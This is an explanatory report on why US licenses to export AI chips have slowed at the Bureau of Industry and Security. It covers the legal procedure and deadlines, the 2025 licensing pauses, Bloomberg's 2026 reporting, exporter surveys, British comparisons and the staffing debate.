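# Delays in US export licensing of AI chips: approval times and staffing at the Bureau of Industry and Security

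## How the United States licenses chip exports

Exporters in the United States can send most commercial goods abroad without a government license. The main exception is dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Many of these require a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. Advanced semiconductors are among them, and since October 2022 BIS has placed special controls on the most powerful ones, the AI chips (such as Nvidia's leading data-center products) that companies use to train and run large AI models. In 2026 a public dispute arose over how long BIS takes to process these licenses, including licenses for chips bound for allied countries. Much of the dispute concerns who handles an application and how long the rules give them.

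### The bureau and its law

BIS had two main branches for most of its history, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Export Administration reviews license applications, issues licenses and writes export rules. Export Enforcement's special agents investigate violations. In fiscal year 2022 BIS gained a third office, which protects the US supply chain for information and communications technology from foreign adversaries, a mission separate from export controls. More than half of the positions BIS added after 2013 went to that office, so growth in the bureau's total staff is a poor measure of how many people review applications.

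Export Administration does not write every rule that BIS publishes. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a chip rule and said that the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, and the Treasury had ordered and drafted it.

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An earlier statute, from 1979, had lapsed, and the government had kept its export rules in force under an emergency-powers law. The 2018 act gave those rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a permanent legal basis. Its licensing provisions, in the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* and the section after it, require the Secretary of Commerce to set up a procedure that includes other agencies, to decide applications "in an expeditious manner" and to tell applicants the status of their applications. They also forbid application fees, so BIS cannot charge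 exporters for faster service or use their fees to hire more reviewers.

### When an exporter needs a license

Four facts do most of the work in deciding whether a sale needs a license. In BIS's *Part 732*, a step-by-step guide to the EAR, they are what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. (The guide lists a fifth, other conduct such as financing a weapons project.)

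An exporter first finds the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. AI chips fall mainly under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Goods covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that match no entry are classed as EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a license. The EAR can also cover goods made abroad with US technology, which matters for chips because Nvidia has its leading processors made in Taiwan.

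The exporter then checks the destination. For most entries, this means consulting the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control. An X in the grid means the sale needs a license unless an EAR license exception applies. Some entries list their destinations directly. BIS has changed the list of countries for AI chips more than once, most recently on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

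An export may need a license because of who the buyer is, even if the item and the destination country do not require one. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that it reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy. BIS requires a license for the goods named in each entry, in addition to any the ordinary rules require, with almost no exceptions. Each entry also states the policy under which BIS reviews applications to supply that buyer. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury maintains the list. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. In September 2025 BIS applied the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities,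 but it suspended this change two months later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027.

The use of the goods can matter just as much. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires a license to send AI chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China. The same chip may not need a license if it is sold to a data center in the same country that has no such customers.

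### The path of an application

A US company that needs a license to ship AI chips to a data center abroad files an electronic form, which BIS estimates takes about 30 minutes. BIS then registers the application by entering it into its processing system. Review time is counted in calendar days from registration rather than from filing.

President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), set out the procedure for what happens next, and BIS's *Part 750* incorporates it into the EAR. Every deadline in the table below is the same in both texts.

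BIS has nine days to do an initial review, in which it checks that the company has classified the chips correctly and asks for any missing documents. Within that time, it can return the application if the sale needs no license, decide the case itself, or refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State at the same time. The regulation directs BIS to decide cases without referral as far as possible. But each department has the right to see any application, and BIS can skip a department only for the types of cases that department has agreed to leave to BIS.

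In this stage, the interagency review, Defense concentrates on goods that the United States controls for national security and regional stability, Energy on nuclear proliferation, and State on a wider range that includes human rights concerns and sanctions. Each department has ten days to identify missing information and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If it sends no such recommendation within the 30 days, it is treated as having no objection, so in principle no department can delay a license by failing to respond.

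When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, a body of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary of Commerce appoints its chair, who hears the recommendations and decides alone. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials at the level of assistant secretary vote and the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration presides. Further appeals go to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president.

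| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Latest day on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, Energy, State | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal | Head of a dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
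| Appeal to the president | Head of a dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

Both texts require BIS to resolve every application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days of registration. The separate stages add up to 90 days if a case goes through all of them and each takes its full time. An application on which the departments agree should have all its recommendations by day 39. Neither text sets a date by which BIS must then issue the license, so an undisputed application can wait inside the bureau from day 39 to day 90 without breaking any deadline.

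Representative Gregory Meeks's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* partly shows what happens inside BIS at that point. It proposes that BIS report to Congress each quarter how many applications are at each internal stage: received, on hold without action, referred to another department, signed off by a licensing officer, countersigned, and validated. An application must therefore still be countersigned and validated after a licensing officer signs off on it.

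### How binding the 90 days are

The 90-day limit rests on Clinton's order and the EAR, which a president and BIS can change without a vote in Congress. The 2018 act contains two related statements, but both are a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding expression of opinion. One, in U.S. Code section 4814, is that licensing should be consistent with the order, and the other is that the Secretary should make best efforts to finish applications generally within 30 days. Many people nonetheless describe the 90-day limit as statutory. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a 2026 survey of exporters by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, does so and adds that the act codified the order. The findings in Meeks's proposal also say that the act codified it. Meeks would write a 90-day timeline into the act, but his version says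 that the Secretary "should" decide by then, not that the Secretary must.

An exporter also can do little to enforce the limit. Clinton stated in the order that it concerned only the internal management of the executive branch and gave no one a right to sue the government over it. Neither the order nor the regulation makes approval automatic after 90 days.

The clock can stop, too, and an application can therefore stay open for well over 90 days and still be within the limit. BIS leaves these periods out of the count:

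- delays to which the applicant agrees, including talks about changes to the sale after BIS has announced that it means to refuse
- the time an applicant takes to supply information that a reviewing department has requested
- pre-license checks, in which US officials verify who the foreign buyer is, provided that the government requests the check within five days of deciding it needs one and reports the analysis within five days
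- requests to a foreign government for assurances about how the buyer will use the goods, again with short deadlines for each step
- consultations with other governments, or reviews by international export control groups, where an agreement requires them
- notice to Congress for certain sales, and special security arrangements for satellite launches

The list does not include a shortage of reviewers or a policy hold, in which an application waits because senior officials have not settled the policy that applies to it. Time lost to either counts toward the 90 days unless the applicant agrees to wait.

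### Outcomes, appeals and the under secretary

Approval is one of three possible outcomes of an application. If BIS approves an application, the company may ship the goods listed in it to the named parties for the stated use, subject to any conditions on the license. BIS can later revoke the license without notice.

Denying a license takes longer than approving one. Within five days of deciding to deny an application, BIS must send the company a letter with its reasons and any changes that might lead to approval. The company has 20 days to reply. The denial becomes final unless BIS tells the company by the 45th day after the letter that the decision has changed.

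BIS can also return an application without action, usually because it lacks information or contains errors. The company may correct it and reapply, but BIS treats this as a new application and restarts the count of processing time, the number of days from registration to decision. One slow sale can therefore appear in the statistics as two quicker cases.

A company that is denied a license can appeal to the under secretary of commerce for industry and security, who heads BIS. BIS's *Part 756* gives the company 45 days from the date on the written notice to file. The under secretary must decide "within a reasonable time", and the decision is final. Because the procedure covers actions that BIS has taken and the deadline runs from a written notice, a company whose application is still pending appears to have nothing to appeal.

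The order and the regulation give the under secretary a defined role only in appeals. The Secretary of Commerce has the power to decide licenses and can delegate it, and the under secretary supervises the officials who use it. Neither text requires the under secretary to sign individual licenses or prevents the under secretary from asking to see them before they are issued.

### Friction between the agencies

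The reviewing departments have trouble seeing the file they are supposed to share, GAO found when its auditors interviewed officials at all four departments between February 2024 and June 2025. BIS processes applications in its own unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified system that belongs to Defense. It keeps background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website, which only a limited number of staff at Defense and Energy can open. Energy officials told the auditors that they do not always know that a report on a buyer exists.

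Some reviewers at times recommended denial simply to start a dispute, because BIS circulates additional information to everyone involved once a case is in dispute. The officials said this can waste effort and lengthen the process. It also means that some of the disputes that reach the Operating Committee are really about getting information rather than whether to grant the license.

Defense and BIS also disagreed about license conditions. Defense said BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS said it had removed conditions from five of the licenses and imposed them on the other two. It said the removed conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or concerned goods and uses that were not part of the sale. They also interpreted a 2014 BIS memorandum on the subject differently. In 2023, BIS agreed to send such cases to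 dispute resolution instead of removing the conditions itself. This protects the other departments' say but, according to BIS, adds to processing times.

GAO recommended that Commerce give reviewers access to all relevant information and consult them before changing conditions, and Commerce agreed. The amount of delay these problems caused is unknown, because the auditors relied on what officials told them and did not count the tactical denials or the days they added. The practices predate the delays that exporters complained about in 2026.

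## The April 2026 report and the events behind it

On April 10, 2026, Bloomberg published Maggie Eastland's investigation into BIS's licensing work, *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck*. It describes how slow licensing, the loss of experienced staff and a lack of policy direction at the bureau stood in the way of President Donald Trump's goal of selling far more American AI chips abroad. TTNews, a transport trade newspaper, reprinted the text as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

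### What the claims rest on

More than 20 people familiar with the bureau spoke to Bloomberg, and all asked for anonymity. Bloomberg also had an industry letter, personnel data and photographs of an internal document. Some claims are therefore much better supported than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left | Bloomberg's review of LinkedIn profiles and the agency's website, plus interviews |
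| BIS as a whole had shrunk by 101 people, or 19%, since 2024 | Office of Personnel Management data |
| Chip licenses for allies took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025 | Data that an industry association compiled from its members |
| All licenses took 38 days on average in fiscal 2023 | BIS's annual report for that year |
| Exports worth billions of dollars were waiting, some of them for allies | The association's letter to Commerce |
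| BIS processed about 25% fewer licenses in 2025 | Two unnamed people familiar with the data |
| BIS suspended all license processing in early 2025 | One unnamed person, and photos of a licensing officer's procedures document |
| The under secretary can review and block nearly every license | Several unnamed people |

The staffing figure for Export Administration compares the number of people who left with a baseline from a March 2024 budget request, but does not show how many of them BIS replaced. The personnel data show a net loss, but for the whole bureau, including offices not involved in licensing.

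The 25% fall is hard to check because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, published after Bloomberg's story, has no count for 2024. It gives about 30,500 applications processed in calendar 2025, about 20% below the nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023, which is consistent with a fall.

Several outsiders, including a member of Congress, two researchers and a former acting head of BIS, gave on-the-record opinions about the bureau and its leaders. All the accounts of events inside the bureau came from people Bloomberg did not name.

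Commerce Department spokespeople declined to comment, but an unnamed person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that applications had fallen by 15% between 2024 and 2025 and that a government shutdown had also reduced the number processed. The same person denied that closer control by senior officials had caused a backlog. White House spokesman Kush Desai defended a "hands-on approach" to licensing.

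### How 76 days became a doubling for AI chips

The best-known figures for approval times are 76 days and 38 days. The 76-day average comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip industry's trade body, whose members include Intel, AMD and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. It covers licenses to export both older-generation and cutting-edge chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom in the first half of 2025. The 38-day figure is the government's own average for all types of export license, to all destinations, in fiscal 2023 (October 2022 through September 2023).

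The first figure is roughly double the second, as Bloomberg noted, but the two averages cover different goods, destinations and periods, and were measured by different parties. They therefore do not show that any one group of licenses began taking twice as long.

Bloomberg used fiscal 2023 data because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published nothing more recent. BIS's later report gives an average time for all licenses of 60 days in calendar 2024 and 62 days in calendar 2025, so most of the increase since 2023 came before Trump returned to office in January 2025.

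Other outlets soon lost these distinctions. The key points above TTNews's copy of the article state that the bureau's problems "are slowing AI chip exports", but the article's first sentence says only that they put Trump's goal at risk. In Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, Luke James reported that turnaround times had "ballooned to 76 days" from an average of 38 in 2023, and mentioned neither the SIA nor the allied countries. The sentence ends a paragraph on AI chips for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, under a headline about AI chips for China. James also attributed the 76 days to the loss of licensing staff and a more complex caseload, which Bloomberg had not done.

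Bloomberg's story contains no approval time for AI chips, for allies or anyone else, but a reader of the shorter version would reasonably conclude that approval times for these chips had doubled.

### The suspension of early 2025

The delays exporters complained of began within weeks of Trump's inauguration. On his first day, Trump ordered the Commerce and State departments to recommend changes to the export control system. BIS began pausing many license reviews around February 5, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). The bureau made no public announcement. Licensing officers confirmed to lawyers that they had orders to "hold without action" every application filed after that date, according to the law firm Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications* (2025).

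Accounts differ on how formal the hold on licenses was. Soon after the Senate confirmed Howard Lutnick as Commerce Secretary on February 18, the SIA sent its members an internal message, which Export Compliance Daily saw. According to the SIA's sources, BIS had not imposed a formal hold. The sources said that James Rockas, the acting under secretary, had asked to review licenses to make sure they matched policy, and that licensing officers had put some applications on hold in the meantime. But the trade lawyer Doug Jacobson said that the head of a BIS division had confirmed a freeze to one of his clients.

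The difference between the two accounts hardly mattered to exporters, because either way the freeze was a policy hold and the 90-day clock kept running. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, knew of no earlier freeze on this scale, and an industry official with more than two decades in the field said, "I've never seen them stop like this."

The pause eased at the end of February, when the bureau's chief of staff, Robert Burkett, replaced Rockas as acting under secretary. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* drew on records in the online portal where exporters track their applications. Some applications that BIS had marked "Hold Without Action" earlier in the month had since gone to the other departments for review, and BIS had approved one as recently as February 25. Several lawyers believed that BIS was still holding the more sensitive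 applications, such as those for advanced technology bound for China.

The relief ended in late March, when officials reinstated the pause, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties* (2025). By then BIS had a permanent head, the trade lawyer Jeffrey Kessler, who had become under secretary earlier that month.

This reporting from 2025 supports Bloomberg's claim that a suspension was in force in March and lasted months, although "all license processing" seems too strong for late February, when some cases were moving. According to people familiar with the remarks, Kessler insisted at a staff meeting in February 2026 that there was no pause and that the agency's statistics showed no change in the licenses it issued. Some staff reportedly groaned. The person who defended the bureau to Bloomberg called this account false.

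The SIA's 76-day average covers January through June 2025, so it probably reflects the pause as well as the bureau's usual processing time.

### The August backlog, the shutdown and the war

In June 2025 a BIS official acknowledged that applications were taking longer than usual, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025). The delays became national news on August 1, when Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stalled. Marine Link also ran the story, as *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

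Its main example was the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Nvidia said on July 14 that the government had promised it licenses, but more than two weeks later BIS had issued none. Other exporters described similar waits for licenses to ship chipmaking equipment to China and sensors, radar and sonar to Latin America and elsewhere.

Reuters also quoted one US official who said the backlog was the longest in more than three decades. Tom's Hardware's retelling, *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*, attributed the claim to "officials" and put the period at 30 years in its headline. The claim may be true, but it rests on a single unnamed person, and Reuters gave no more exact count of pending applications than "thousands".

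The retelling left out that Reuters's sources stressed BIS was still approving some licenses, especially for allied countries. This is consistent with the SIA's figure, since BIS can approve a license after a long delay, but it suggests that the worst of the backlog in the summer of 2025 was in exports to other countries.

That September, BIS issued a rule on companies part-owned by Entity List firms. China responded within days by limiting access to rare earth magnets, and BIS suspended the rule that autumn as part of a trade truce between Trump and President Xi Jinping. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that career staff had warned Kessler the rule would be hard to carry out. They cited the episode as an example of how trade negotiations left staff with unclear directions. The anonymous person who defended the bureau disputed their account, including the claim that staff had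 warned Kessler.

Also in the last quarter of 2025, the federal government shut down for 43 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that the shutdown had slowed license reviews at Commerce and the other departments involved. It may have raised the average for the full year, but it cannot explain the SIA's figure of 76 days, because the half-year that the SIA measured had ended by June.

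The same is true of the war with Iran, which began in late February 2026. Bloomberg reported that the war had distracted top officials from the drive to export more technology and led Trump to postpone a summit with Xi until May. Access to AI chips was an expected topic at the summit, so the postponement also delayed a discussion that could have settled part of US policy on them. Bloomberg gave no figure for the war's effect on licensing, and all the processing times in its story predate the war.

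### What followed

The main events since the story appeared are these:

- **By late July 2026:** BIS published the annual report with the averages of 62 and 60 days.
- **July 29:** Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Lutnick and Kessler. Warren (2026) cited Bloomberg's story, contrasted the 62 days with the 38 of 2023 without mentioning the 60 of 2024, and asked for an explanation by August 12.
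- **November 11:** Axios published Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, who reported from six unnamed sources that Trump had approved action against the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China three times since May, and that Lutnick and Kessler had resisted it. A Commerce spokesperson denied one part of the account, a confrontation between Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and did not immediately comment on the rest.
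- **November 13:** Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay in restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore company that faces accusations of shipping advanced Nvidia chips into China. The company had said there was "no evidence" of such exports, according to Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*.
- **November 19:** BIS published its new rule on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS had never enforced.
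- **November 23:** Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, as reported by Neal (2026), in *Top Trump Goon Thrown to the Wolves by His Own Team*.

The November dispute was about Commerce's delays in imposing restrictions, whereas Bloomberg's April story was mostly about slow licensing. Lutnick and Kessler were at the center of both. In early December 2026 Lutnick was still Commerce Secretary and Kessler still headed BIS. The department said that Lutnick had "full confidence" in Kessler's leadership, according to Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'* (2026). Lutnick had agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

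## The exporters' case: delays lose sales to foreign rivals

American exporters say that slow licensing loses them customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association made this complaint in a letter to the Commerce Department that Bloomberg reviewed. In the account TTNews reprinted, the association said that approvals were taking several months and that billions of dollars of exports were waiting, including products for US allies. "These delays undermine U.S. competitiveness and run counter to the administration's goals," it wrote.

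Bloomberg did not break down the billions by product or destination, so the share involving allies is unknown. A person familiar with the bureau responded that chips for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. That would limit the number of such licenses, but it doesn't show how long each one takes.

### Why a late license can cost a sale

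A company building a chip factory or a data center has to plan its purchases around delivery dates. An American supplier can promise a price and a production date, but not when it will receive an export license. If a foreign supplier sells a comparable product and can commit to a delivery date, the buyer has a good reason to switch. The buyer may stay with the new supplier for later orders once its engineers have learned the new equipment.

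A delay can be worse for an exporter than a refusal, which the exporter can at least appeal. While an application is pending, the company cannot tell the buyer whether it can deliver, and it may be paying to store the goods. TelecomLead's *Semiconductor cos want review of Trump's chip export policy* reports that SEMI, a trade body for companies that supply the chip industry, called delays de facto denials in a letter to Joe Biden's nominee for Commerce Secretary.

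The industry also links lost sales to future technology. Oxman (2026), who heads the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), told a House subcommittee in April that US chip companies made about three-quarters of their 2023 sales abroad and spend on average 20% of revenue on research and development. By this argument, a sale lost to a foreign rival also funds the rival's next product. Oxman warned that export controls must not push countries that should be core customers toward alternatives, and said the Chinese company Huawei was trying to sell AI chips in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. He was speaking about export controls in general and gave no figures for licensing delays.

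Trade bodies were making much the same case well before the present slowdown. In September 2019 the SIA asked for prompt approval of sales to Huawei that raised no security concerns, particularly where foreign companies sold competing products, according to the South China Morning Post's *US semiconductor companies urge Trump hurry Huawei licenses*. The SIA also wants more than faster licensing. In April 2025 it called for a "comprehensive evaluation" of whether the chip controls were protecting national security, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025). A letter from the SIA is therefore weak evidence that licensing has become worse. Two surveys of individual companies offer more specific evidence.

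### What exporters reported

CSIS surveyed exporters between January and March 2026. It sent its questionnaire through the SIA, ITI and SEMI, and asked each company for one reply, from its head of trade compliance or someone in a similar job. It received 41 responses, of which 31 had substantive answers. About two-thirds of these companies were in the semiconductor industry, and 94% had more than 500 employees.

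Of the respondents, 56% reported an average review time of more than 180 days, twice the 90-day limit. A third reported averages between 300 and 390 days, and only 22% reported an average within the limit. More than three-quarters (78%) said reviews had become longer over the previous 12 months, and most of those called the increase significant.

Of the companies, 54% said they had lost business or contracts because of delays, and a similar share said they had lost customers to foreign competitors. Delays had also damaged relations with existing customers, according to 62%. Companies also reported inventory holding costs (42%), legal and consulting fees (35%) and penalties for late delivery (12%). Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where an application stood, an expense smaller exporters may not be able to afford.

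Among those who gave a figure, 76% had more than $10 million of exports waiting on a license, and 24% had more than $50 million.

In the CSIS survey, 88% of respondents said that foreign companies made products comparable to theirs, most often in China, the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Respondents who knew about licensing abroad said that most allied governments finished their reviews within 60 days, compared with six to 12 months or longer in the United States. But they were split on whether foreign competitors faced comparable controls, with 43% saying that they did not and 39% saying that they did.

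The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran a shorter survey in July 2026, with 31 respondents mainly from technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare. The results appear in Sarah Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*. Of the companies, 66% had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. Before Trump's second term, similar licenses had taken one to three months, according to 56% of companies.

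For 82% of companies, foreign suppliers offered comparable alternatives to the goods awaiting licenses. Most of these companies said the alternatives were available from both Chinese and other foreign suppliers. Because of delays, 73% had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 55% had lost sales to competitors from other countries, while 36% put their losses at tens of millions of dollars or more.

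Sean Stein, the council's president, had warned of this a year earlier, telling Reuters in August 2025 that Chinese companies were making deals with other suppliers while American applications waited, in a story carried by Marine Link. After the survey, he said the lost business was in the billions, according to Michigan Public's *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026).

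### How many companies stand behind the percentages

Both surveys are small, and some of the most striking results come from only part of the sample. CSIS calculated each percentage from the companies that answered that question. The company counts in the table are inferred from the rounded percentages, except for the total of 21, which Zheng gives.

| Finding | Survey | Share | Likely number of companies |
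|---|---|---|---|
| Average review longer than 180 days | CSIS | 56% | 15 of 27 |
| Average review within the 90-day limit | CSIS | 22% | 6 of 27 |
| Lost business or contracts | CSIS | 54% | 14 of 26 |
| More than $10 million of exports delayed | CSIS | 76% | 13 of 17 |
| Long reviews are a challenge | Zheng | 95% | 20 of 21 |
| Pending licenses cover goods with foreign alternatives | Zheng | 82% | 9 of 11 |
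| Lost sales to Chinese competitors | Zheng | 73% | 8 of 11 |

The council's percentages on lost sales and foreign alternatives all correspond to whole numbers of companies out of 11, so probably only about a third of its respondents answered those questions. Companies with no losses to report may well have skipped them. The smaller totals are easy to miss. Michigan Public, for example, reported the 95% figure as a share of all 31 companies.

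CSIS's headline finding that delays affect "billions of dollars in exports" depends on a single reply of $6.5 billion, which CSIS could not verify. CSIS calls that figure an extreme outlier that may reflect the company's total exposure across a product line. It also lists individual replies of $100 million, $160 million and $600 million. With the $6.5 billion, these are probably the only replies above $50 million. Without it, the replies add up to roughly $1 billion to $1.35 billion, although companies that kept their figures private could raise the total.

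CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply to its survey, and that it distributed the survey through associations whose members have a direct interest in licensing policy. ITI alone has 80 members, so most of the companies that could have taken part probably did not. The associations did not fund the research, write the questions or see the results before publication. One of the two authors, Kate Koren, left BIS in January 2026, the month the survey began. Koren knew the bureau from the inside but may also have formed views about how it was run. The council lobbies on the issue it surveyed, and the same company could have answered both surveys.

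The larger problem with using these results in the argument about allies is that they largely reflect trade with China. The council asked mainly about that trade. CSIS surveyed a more varied group, but 77% of its respondents named China as a primary market, and it says it cannot separate delays on licenses for allies from delays on licenses for countries of concern. Its closest comparison is between companies that named China as a primary market, which reported a median review time of 210 days (n=20), and the others, which reported 135 days (n=7).

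The gap is consistent with respondents' belief that BIS was keeping their China applications in a policy hold. The 135 days is weak evidence that licenses for other destinations were also late, because it is one company's answer, the median of seven, and companies that do not count China as a primary market may still sell there or to other destinations that BIS reviews closely.

Neither survey reports how the delayed applications ended, so the surveys don't show how much harm the delays caused. If BIS would have refused a sale, the exporter would have lost the customer even without the delay, and a supporter of strict controls would say that the system had worked. Some Chinese buyers would probably have moved to domestic suppliers anyway, since China is spending heavily on its own chip industry. Oxman put China's planned investment at $142 billion.

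Even so, the surveys are good evidence that some large American exporters have been waiting far longer than 90 days. Companies know when they applied and whether they have had an answer, so the waits they report depend less on opinion than their estimates of lost sales do. The legal clock can stop for reasons such as missing information, but routine pauses are unlikely to explain company averages of 300 days or more. Some of these exporters plausibly lost contracts as a result, but samples like these can't show how common such losses are among all exporters or how much they total.

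The long waits are compatible with the official average of 62 days for 2025, which the Bureau of Industry and Security calculated from about 30,500 processed applications. Each application has equal weight in that average, so many quick, routine cases can outweigh a few hundred slow ones, whereas the surveys weight each company equally, however many applications it files. The official average also excludes applications that have waited a year without a decision, which the council specifically asked about. CSIS compares its respondents' waiting times with the 38-day average for 2023, but that figure covers all exporters and all goods, and chip companies may already have been waiting longer that year.

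### Two cases outside the surveys

In August 2025, Gary Dickerson, chief executive of the American chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials, told investors that a "large backlog of pending export license applications" was one of three reasons for a weaker forecast (*Q3 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). The other two were that Chinese customers were still absorbing equipment they had already bought, and that demand from makers of the most advanced chips was uneven. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so such statements carry more weight than anonymous survey replies.

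The company expected revenue to fall from a record $7.3 billion to about $6.7 billion in the next quarter, but did not say how much of the drop came from licensing. As a precaution, it had assumed that BIS would issue none of the pending licenses that quarter, so the forecast included a loss that had not yet happened. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Firm Projects Continued BIS Export Licensing Delays* (2025) linked the uncertainty about licensing partly to the bureau's repeated pauses in licensing that year.

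The same company's record also shows why BIS might want to look closely at these sales. In February 2026, the company agreed to pay a $252 million penalty for exporting chipmaking equipment to a firm on the Entity List.

In the other case, customers were preparing to switch suppliers. The South Korean memory chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix have factories in China that use American equipment. From 2023 they could import this equipment without a license for each shipment. BIS revoked that permission in 2025, and in December the companies received annual licenses instead. By August 2026 both were testing tools from a Chinese manufacturer, according to the Foreign Policy In Focus opinion article *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, which cites the Japan Times.

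This is close to what the SIA fears, since the customers are companies from an allied country and the rival is Chinese. But the two companies had not decided to use the Chinese tools on a large scale. They also worried that the United States might cut off spare parts altogether, and faster processing would do little to remove that worry. BIS describes the earlier permission as a loophole that it closed.

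### How fast Britain decides

Official British figures give some support to the claim that allied governments decide faster. Britain aims to finish 70% of applications for standard licenses, which cover specified goods for a specified buyer, within 20 working days (about four weeks) and 99% within 60 (about 12 weeks). Britain is moving its licensing from one computer system to another and publishes separate results for each.

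| Period and system | Median, working days | Finished within 20 working days | Finished within 60 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, new system | 19 | 53% | 91% |
| 2025, old system | 20 | 51% | 72% |
| January–March 2026, new system | 16 | 66% | 92% |
| January–March 2026, old system | 18 | 55% | 78% |

The results for 2025 come from the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), and those for early 2026 from the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). The new system handled 87% of standard applications in 2025, so a typical British exporter had an answer in just under four weeks. This fits what CSIS's respondents said about allied governments, at least for Britain.

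However, Britain missed both targets in 2025 and has met the 99% target only twice since introducing it in 2013. Officials blamed more complicated cases, sanctions and the change of computer system. Roughly one application in ten took more than 12 weeks.

These figures are hard to compare with the American 62 days. The British figure is a median, the time within which half of the cases finish, while BIS's is a mean, which a few very long cases can pull up. Britain also leaves out days when the application is back with the exporter for more information, and its new system counts only from the exporter's latest amendment.

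The goods also differ. British standard licenses cover both weapons and dual-use goods, and the largest non-military group in 2025 was equipment and software for information security. Advanced chips and the machines that make them were not among the five largest groups. The destinations differ less than one might expect. Britain issued 622 permanent licenses for exports to China that year, second only to the 637 for the United States.

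Britain is also not one of the competitors that CSIS's respondents named most often. Its fast licensing is little evidence of how quickly Japan or South Korea licenses chipmaking equipment. A Chinese manufacturer selling to a Chinese chip factory needs no export license, so it would keep some advantage even if BIS met every deadline.

A bill introduced in April 2026 by Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, would produce much better data. They took up the exporters' argument that companies need predictable licenses to meet their contracts, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. The bill would require BIS to report average and median processing times to two congressional committees every quarter, broken down by the buyer's country and the product's control code, according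 to a summary on Congress Docket. The committees could then compare how long AI chip licenses take for Japan and for China.

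## The case that the bureau has too few people

Many people who follow export controls blame these waits on a staff shortage at BIS. Jacob Feldgoise, a senior data research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Bloomberg that staffing cuts leave the bureau less able to revise export rules, foresee the side effects of new controls and process licenses on time. In the story that TTNews reprinted, Gregory Allen, a senior adviser at CSIS, called not investing in the bureau "penny-wise and pound-foolish."

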